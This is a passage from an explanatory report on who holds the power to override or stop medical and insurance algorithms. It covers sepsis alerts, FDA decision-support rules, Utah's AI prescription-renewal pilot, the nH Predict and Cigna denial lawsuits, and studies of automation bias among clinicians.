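Finally, a nurse carries out the rule, and a doctor orders any treatment the rule doesn't already cover. Hart's patient may well have had sepsis, in which case the score was right, the danger came from the rule, and a more accurate model would not have helped her. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines suggest giving patients in shock at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram within three hours, or 1.8 litres for a 60-kilogram patient. That much fluid is reasonable for most patients but risky for one whose kidneys have failed, so an exception for dialysis patients in the workflow rule might have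 helped her.

Hospitals divide the power to stop a tool in different ways, but this is a typical arrangement:

| Action | Who can usually take it | Clinical ground | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | A triage nurse for an urgency level, a doctor for a treatment | A finding about the patient contradicts the score or makes the standard response dangerous | The same rule for other patients |
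| Silence an alert | A nurse or doctor for one patient, the hospital's software team for a whole ward | Staff have already assessed or treated the patient | The scoring, and sometimes the duty to respond |
| Halt the tool across the hospital | A committee that oversees clinical software, or a senior executive | False alarms have risen, or the patients have changed | The contract and the installed software |
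| Withdraw the tool | The hospital for itself, the supplier for all customers, a regulator if the tool is a medical device | The tool adds nothing to existing care, or carries a serious risk | Nothing, at the places it covers |

Silencing an alert is the easiest of these and has the least effect. A nurse who dismisses a pop-up may still have to draw blood, because the protocol continues to apply.

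### Nurses who had to follow the alert

Hart had a good clinical reason to object but no clear authority to act on it. The charge nurse had rejected his objection, and the woman avoided the fluids only because he disobeyed and a doctor happened to be within earshot. Under a rule that let any nurse who objects summon a doctor within minutes, her care would not have depended on chance. A hospital spokesperson told the magazine they could not comment on a specific case, and said AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams.

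*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes a stricter arrangement. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis in California, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She thought it was wrong because leukaemia can raise the white-cell count, as infection can. She could depart from the protocol with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, as the protocol required. Following a probably false alert was safer for her than questioning it, although the patient bore the cost of the test and a small risk of infection.

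At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, intensive-care nurse Elven Mitchell estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser told Scientific American that care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously.

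There is a reasonable case for Kaiser's policy. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) studied an alert system at Kaiser hospitals in Northern California, probably the one Mitchell uses. Remote nurses screened the alerts before contacting the ward. Patients who triggered an alert where the system was running were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients where it wasn't. If staff could ignore alerts whenever they were busy, some of that benefit might disappear. But Hart and Beebe were objecting to a duty to treat a patient, which is much harder to defend than a duty to look at one.

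In 2023 UC Davis began trying BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Before the launch, Beebe, as a union representative, had used the nurses' contract to demand a meeting with managers. She asked how quickly nurses had to respond to alerts and got few clear answers. Managers said the device could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, but she pointed out that its measurements would change late in such a stroke, well after the patient's speech or balance. The hospital stopped using BioButton after about a year. According to Beebe, nurses were noticing the sickest patients' problems sooner than the device did. UC Davis said only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

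These accounts show how workflow rules can take away a nurse's power to override, but not how often they do. Journalists chose the nurses, and nurses' unions were campaigning against hospital AI at the time.

### When the nurse and the software disagree

Nurses sometimes misjudge urgency too. *Improving ED Emergency Severity Index Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning and Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) compared nurses with a triage program called KATE. Expert clinicians reviewed past emergency visits and agreed on the correct urgency level for each. KATE matched the experts in about 76% of cases, and the nurses who had seen the patients matched them in about 60%.

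KATE and the nurses must have disagreed in at least 16% of cases, and when only one of them was right, it was more often the software. The gap in accuracy was widest at the boundary between levels two and three, which separates patients who should not wait from those who can. KATE was right about 80% of the time there, compared with 41% for the nurses.

These figures probably make the software look better than it is. The experts worked from written records, as KATE did, so they couldn't consider anything a nurse had noticed but not written down. Several of the researchers worked for the company that sells KATE. The nurses also never saw its suggestions, so the study can't show whether they would have overridden the wrong ones. Experiments suggest that clinicians often accept wrong advice from AI even when they are free to reject it.

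Still, the result is a good reason not to let nurses overrule every score without review. A hospital could let a nurse raise a patient's urgency alone but ask for a second opinion before lowering it below the software's suggestion. Raising it wrongly makes other patients wait longer, which is usually less dangerous than delaying care for someone with a hidden bleed.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-studied hospital alert is the original sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that weights each input and converts the sum into a risk score. It calculates a new score every 15 minutes from inputs that include vital signs, test results, diagnoses and medication orders.

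Hospitals had little independent evidence about Epic's sepsis prediction model until Wong and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They applied the model to 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (about 7%). The researchers used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range.

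The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18%. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model would score the one with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83% on this measure in its own documents.

For every 1,000 hospital stays, these results work out as follows:

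| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The number of flagged patients that staff must check to find one case of sepsis is the total flagged divided by the true cases among them:

6,971 ÷ 843 ≈ 8.3

If each check takes five minutes, which is a guess, that comes to about 41 minutes of work per case, assuming staff check each patient only once, at the first alert. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would need 109 checks to find one case if they went back every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours. At the same five minutes each, those checks would take about nine hours.

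Even the figure of eight checks is too favourable, because doctors had already recognised many of these patients. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Dividing 6,971 by 183 gives about 38 checks, or a little over three hours, for each patient the alert might have helped.

A hospital might accept that many false alarms for a disease that kills quickly. A rule that made a nurse start treatment for all 38 patients would be harder to justify, since most of them did not have sepsis. The missed cases are arguably a bigger problem, because nobody can override an alert that never appears, and staff may take its absence as reassurance.

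*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) helped explain why the model added so little. Using data from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. That figure fell to 62% when the model used only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected an infection.

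Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It relied less on orders for antibiotics and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and Epic recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients first. The company told Scientific American that the new version performs better, and that studies in clinical settings had found its sepsis model improved outcomes. One randomised trial supports the second claim. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested the original model on 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, Ohio. When doctors and pharmacists could see the alert, patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital. Even a weak model can evidently help if the right people see the alert and can act on it. Because the second version can differ between hospitals, each hospital's committee has to measure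 the false alarms there.

### How Michigan turned the alerts off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI turned off the hospital's Epic sepsis alerts. Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital, and the model was producing false alerts. The committee was concerned that fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had when Epic built the model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes the decision, and one of the paper's co-authors chaired the committee.

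The alert problem extended beyond Michigan. According to a later count at 24 American hospitals, the daily number of Epic sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

The committee had the authority and a reason to act, and it did so without waiting for the alerts to injure somebody or for a full explanation of what had gone wrong. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, kept looking for the fault while their router traded. Michigan's decision also carried less risk than some halts would, because doctors had diagnosed sepsis without the software for decades and could do so again. A hospital that had cut staff because it expected the alerts to catch sepsis would have found it harder to turn them off.

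### Which tools the FDA regulates

A committee can stop a tool only in its own hospital. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act across the United States, but its power depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of that category, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), both by law firms, set out the test. To escape regulation, a program must meet all four conditions:

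- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

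A program that looks for bleeding in head scans fails the first condition. A program that suggests antibiotics and displays the guideline and test results behind each suggestion would probably pass all four. One that produces a risk score with no explanation would have difficulty meeting the fourth.

The fourth condition treats the clinician as the safeguard, which makes it reasonable to regulate the software less. But the condition concerns what the supplier intends the software to let clinicians do. A doctor may be able to review the basis for a recommendation but lack the time. A nurse may review it, disagree, and still have to follow the protocol. The software can qualify for the exemption even when a hospital's workflow rule removes the independent judgement that justified it.

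On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the test with a revised version, which it reissued on 29 January. The main change concerns programs that recommend a single option. The FDA had treated these as devices because it thought an exempt program should offer the clinician a choice. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against them where only one option is "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined that phrase, so suppliers have to work out what it covers.

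The FDA's guidance on urgent decisions changed too, though less clearly. The 2022 version treated software for time-critical decisions as a device and gave sepsis alarms as an example. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) found that the FDA had removed most, but not all, of this language. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm AGG, interprets the new version as still regulating such software. This stricter reading makes sense because someone with two minutes to act can't review much. However, a supplier with a new sepsis alert could still find some support for arguing that its product isn't regulated as a device.

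The commissioner said the revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The guidance is also non-binding, as Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* observes, so the FDA could change its policy again without going to Congress.

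### What outside power is left

The FDA can order a recall of a medical device that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. It still has that power over programs that give a single recommendation, because it has changed only how it enforces the law and, according to Covington, interprets the statute as it did before. But the FDA may learn about problems late if it hasn't reviewed a program before sale and doesn't require reports afterwards.

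Suppliers of exempt software do not have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices before or after sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and the FDA can't recall something that isn't a device. The FDA can regain control in two ways. It can argue that the program never met the four conditions, for instance because clinicians can't see the basis for its recommendations. The Cures Act also lets the FDA bring a decision-support function back under regulation if the agency finds that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but the agency must publish a proposed order and take comments before issuing a final one. This process could eventually remove a dangerous product from hospitals, but it is too slow to stop an alert when it first starts to fail.

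Other authorities have narrower powers. A state attorney general can pursue a supplier for misleading claims, as Texas did in 2024 when it settled with Pieces Technologies over the advertised accuracy of its hospital software. Licensing boards can discipline a clinician but not a program. Courts usually become involved after somebody has been harmed. The hospital's own committee is therefore often the only body that can quickly stop an exempt tool, and a small hospital may not have such a committee.

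### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing an arrangement that would remove the clinician from decisions to renew prescriptions. Doctronic, a health-technology company, runs an AI system that renews them for patients with chronic conditions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs. The roughly 190 permitted medicines include some with serious risks, such as the blood thinner apixaban.

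The state made this possible by suspending some of its own rules. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties have signed, human review decreases in three phases. A doctor checks every decision before it reaches the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, however, reports that the first phase covers 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would make it much longer.

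The pilot is still in its first phase. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The early results, in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, give some idea of what later phases would let through. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second usually thought the software had enough information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

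The software would therefore recommend about 720 renewals per 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and both doctors would question about 22. A random 10% check in the final phase would catch perhaps two of those 22, after the patients had received the medicine. These estimates are rough because the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed it. Utah has begun an independent review.

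Several people can send a single renewal to a human, but very few can end the pilot:

| Who | Power over the pilot |
|---|---|
| Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Can change it, or end it at any time for any reason |
| Doctronic | Can end it at any time for any reason |
| Division of Professional Licensing | Can enforce the suspended rules again once the agreement ends |
| Medical Licensing Board | Can advise |
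| Patient | Can ask for a doctor to review their own renewal |
| Pharmacist | Can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor |
| FDA | Has chosen not to act |

Ending the agreement would remove Doctronic's protection from the state's rules and make further renewals by the AI alone unlawful, but it wouldn't switch the software off. The Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* also allows the immediate removal of a company that breaks the law or its agreement.

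In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made a similar argument, adding that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

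The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. They also claimed "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot if safety benchmarks are not met".

That answers the board's objection well for the first phase, but the objection applies most strongly to the later ones. The agreement also sets no level at which the pilot must stop, though it lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software. Trading firms have to set numerical limits of this kind. The policy office needs no reason to end the agreement, but nothing obliges it to act.

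Individual doctors have even less say than the board. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that Zach Boyd, who directs the policy office, told board members that physicians could not opt out because the service is for patients to choose. The doctor who wrote the original prescription therefore cannot prevent a renewal, even if they object to it. The renewal could also carry the name of a clinician employed by Doctronic who made no decision about it. The agreement protects that clinician from certain licensing penalties if their only role is to be the named prescriber, although patients can still sue.

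The FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. This is hard to reconcile with the test for decision support, which exempts software that advises a health professional, because in the final phase no professional would review most of the recommendations. A former FDA chief counsel said the agency might leave the question to the states or later decide that Doctronic needs its authorisation.

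The board has gained some influence since April. It now has a joint working group with the policy office, and the state has dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list. In October Utah approved three more pilots, including one that lets Nolla Health's software issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Nolla met with the board before receiving approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

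Nolla may remove the clinician from the decision before Doctronic does. After its first 100 patients, the software can send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor will review them weekly. Its agreement is also more precise than Doctronic's about when human review can shrink. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that doctors must first agree with at least 95% of Nolla's prescriptions, and that the software must not have missed any case that required immediate referral. Doctronic's 91% would not meet the first requirement, and its medicines can do considerably more harm than an acne cream.

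## Who can overrule an insurer's algorithm

Doctronic's software in Utah can approve a treatment, while health insurers use software to help decide which treatments they will not pay for. A patient can still get care that an insurer refuses to cover, but may have to go without if they can't afford it.

### How coverage software works

Some software used in coverage decisions predicts how much care a patient will need. The best-known example is nH Predict, from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. It is used for patients who leave hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by patients suing UnitedHealth, the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth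 Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) explains that the output includes an estimated length of stay, the abilities the patient may regain and where similar patients went next.

Other software checks claims against billing rules. Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's illness. If the combination isn't on Cigna's list of accepted pairs, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial.

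### Who can depart from the prediction

The software might predict that an 80-year-old woman who enters a nursing facility after breaking her hip will stay 17 days. UnitedHealth says a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the prediction to help choose when to review whether she still needs to be there. The coordinator can approve more days but can't deny them, and refers doubtful cases to a medical director, who is a physician.

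The case for keeping her there rests on medical necessity. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, covers the stay if she needs skilled care every day and, in practice, can get it only in such a facility. If she meets both conditions, passing day 17 doesn't matter. Under federal guidance from 2024, insurers that run Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, can't end coverage because of a predicted length of stay alone.

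| Who | Power over the decision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Care coordinator | Can approve more days | Can't issue a denial, and allegedly has to meet targets |
| Medical director | Can approve or deny | Works for the insurer's contractor |
| Quality Improvement Organization, an independent reviewer | Can overturn a denial and restore coverage | Acts only if the patient appeals |
| Administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council | Can overturn a denial | Hears the case only after earlier appeals |
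| Federal court | Can enforce the insurer's contract | In the nH Predict case, won't decide whether the patient needed care |

A patient's doctor can send records and support an appeal, but can't make the insurer pay. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. It has not published how long a medical director spends on each case.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023.

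The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, and that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or fired those who did not. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, although there would be more room for exceptions if the target applied to the average across many patients. If the allegation is true, coordinators had the authority to approve more days but risked being disciplined or fired for using it.

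The patients also allege that appeals reversed more than 90% of denials, and they call this the program's error rate.

UnitedHealth denies all of this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It says that only physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. In 2023 a spokesperson called the tool a guide to the help a patient might need (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). But even on UnitedHealth's account, a prediction of a short stay could lead to an earlier coverage review, and so an earlier chance of denial, without the physician ever seeing the prediction.

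The courts have not decided who is right. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore won't settle whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation. It is also not yet clear whether a physician's hurried signature would be enough to keep that promise.

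The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017. They include records on whether its developers designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid coordinators, and what its internal AI review board did. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The order expressly left open whether the company uses nH Predict to decide coverage.

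The same order cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That makes the patients' allegation more plausible, but UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, so the increase alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

On 1 September 2026 the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth add a "filed-rate" defence to its answer. This defence generally stops customers from claiming they overpaid when a regulator had approved the price. The patients had opposed it in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). When UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days later, the court had not yet decided whether the patients could sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. Humana, another insurer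 that used naviHealth, must face similar contract claims in Kentucky, according to Mealey's *Judge: Humana Must Face Some Claims In AI Benefits Processing Case* (2025).

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna records, that the insurer's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once, without opening a patient's file. By comparison, Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

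Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for matching codes and did not use AI. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. This timing does distinguish PxDx from nH Predict, where a denial can end a stay that is still under way. But the patient may still get a bill, and a doctor who sees only a code mismatch can't tell whether there was a good reason for an unusual test.

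Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits at the end of March 2025 but allowed them to amend those claims. He let the patients go ahead with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, which is the duty to act in members' interests. One reason was that Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

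Patients can also find it hard to prove which process rejected their claim. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to argue that PxDx had denied their treatment. Of the six patients named in the suit in early 2025, only two remained after a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on 12 August. Another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), from later that month, shows that the two sides were still exchanging evidence, including nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna. It also shows that a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. Neither suit appears to have produced a finding that Cigna's reviews were unlawful.

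### Why appeals are a weak stop

An appeal can override a denial, but only if the patient starts one. In the earlier cases, mostly trained staff had the power to stop a system. Here, the patient has to act, and may be 91 and recovering from a fracture, with only days to appeal or risk paying for the care. A successful appeal restores coverage for one patient but does not change the software or the workload.

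A high reversal rate might suggest that most denials are wrong, but it covers only the denials that patients challenged. Assume that an insurer issues 1,000 denials, that patients appeal 10% of them, and that reviewers reverse 90% of those. The appeals correct 90 denials, and 910 remain in force. If every reversal corrects a real mistake and every upheld denial was right, the error rate among all denials is:

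error rate = (appeal rate × reversal rate) + (1 − appeal rate) × share of unappealed denials that were wrong

The insurer's figures for appeals don't reveal that last share, and the answer depends almost entirely on it:

| Share of the 900 unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate among all denials | Share of wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 9% | 100% |
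| 20% | 270 | 27% | 33% |
| 90% | 900 | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 990 | 99% | 9% |

The patients' 90% figure for nH Predict would be the true error rate only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true rate lower, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have since sent missing records.

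The complaint also gives an appeal rate of about 0.2%, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. If it did apply to Medicare Advantage, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), has better figures. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Out of every 1,000 requests, insurers denied 120, received about 22 appeals and reversed about 21 denials, leaving about 99 requests denied. The insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all their denials, and nobody knows how many of the rest they would have reversed on appeal.

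NaviHealth's denials were reversed on appeal slightly more often, at 97%. But these figures don't measure the accuracy of nH Predict, because they concern requests for admission, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for those requests in May 2023.

Reversal rates also vary with the type of care. According to the American Hospital Association, insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. The 95% rate for nursing facilities is therefore a good reason to investigate those denials. The most direct way would be to have independent doctors review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed.

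### State laws that reserve denials to clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can make that decision. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by claiming its program isn't AI. It also forbids a tool to base its determination solely on group data, as a tool that makes predictions from similar patients might.

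SB 1120 requires a reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. It doesn't set a minimum time for a review, but California sets maximum times, normally five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, which encourage speed. Nobody could consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so reviews that short would presumably break the law, but a regulator would need the insurer's records to detect them.

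Several states have followed with different wording. Under Nebraska's law, AI can't be the sole basis for a denial. An insurer might claim to meet that test by adding a doctor's signature. Texas goes further and bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, to use independent medical judgement, and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. None of these three laws sets a minimum time for a review.

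State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating the coverage decisions of Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 would not have protected Lokken even if he had lived in California. The California law does not cover most plans that large employers fund themselves, either.

### Medicare's 2026 pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began testing AI-assisted approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The six-year pilot, called WISeR, covers just over a dozen kinds of treatment, including spinal steroid injections and skin substitutes. Officials chose treatments they consider prone to waste or fraud. Spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors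 and delays*.

A different technology company handles the requests in each state. The company's software checks the patient's records against Medicare's existing coverage rules, but a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. That clinician can reject the software's assessment if the treatment meets the rules. The published descriptions of the pilot give no minimum time for this review. The pilot aims to answer requests within 72 hours, but an Ohio urology group said they were taking two weeks, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

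The companies also have a financial reason to deny requests, because Medicare pays them a percentage of what it would have spent on the denied treatments, according to The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, by health economists. Medicare says it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026). Penalties for inappropriate decisions could work if Medicare checks enough denials itself. The appeal rate is a poor measure, because a company will look better if its patients give up instead of appealing.

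Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash and Barnett couldn't tell whether patients had avoided wasteful treatment or missed care they needed.

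Medicare has used some of its power over the companies. Within three months, it had asked at least four of the six for information or a plan to correct problems, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and reported in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The requests concerned delays, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. Medicare can easily notice these problems because doctors complain about them, but it may never learn of a wrong denial that nobody appeals.

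## Why people who may overrule a system often do not

People with the authority to stop a system evidently don't always use it. The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial could have refused any of them. The Citigroup trader could have cancelled the basket instead of dismissing 711 warnings, and commanders could have delayed the strike on Minab.

Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss evidence against it. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject advice from software that was better than their own judgement. Researchers can measure both in experiments because they know which advice is wrong, but staff in a hospital or a military headquarters usually find that out later, if at all.

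### Doctors who follow wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

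Language models can mislead doctors too, even those trained in how these models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

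Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases. The doctors with error-free advice named the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. If the errors did not affect accuracy in the other three cases, accuracy in the cases with flawed advice was about 29 percentage points lower. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

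The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any.

Automation bias is much weaker in some trials. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes one in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. Their accuracy got worse with AI in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). But the software was wrong in only 120 observations, and in 12 of those (10%) pathologists adopted its mistake to harmful effect. That is still far better than the radiologists did in 2023.

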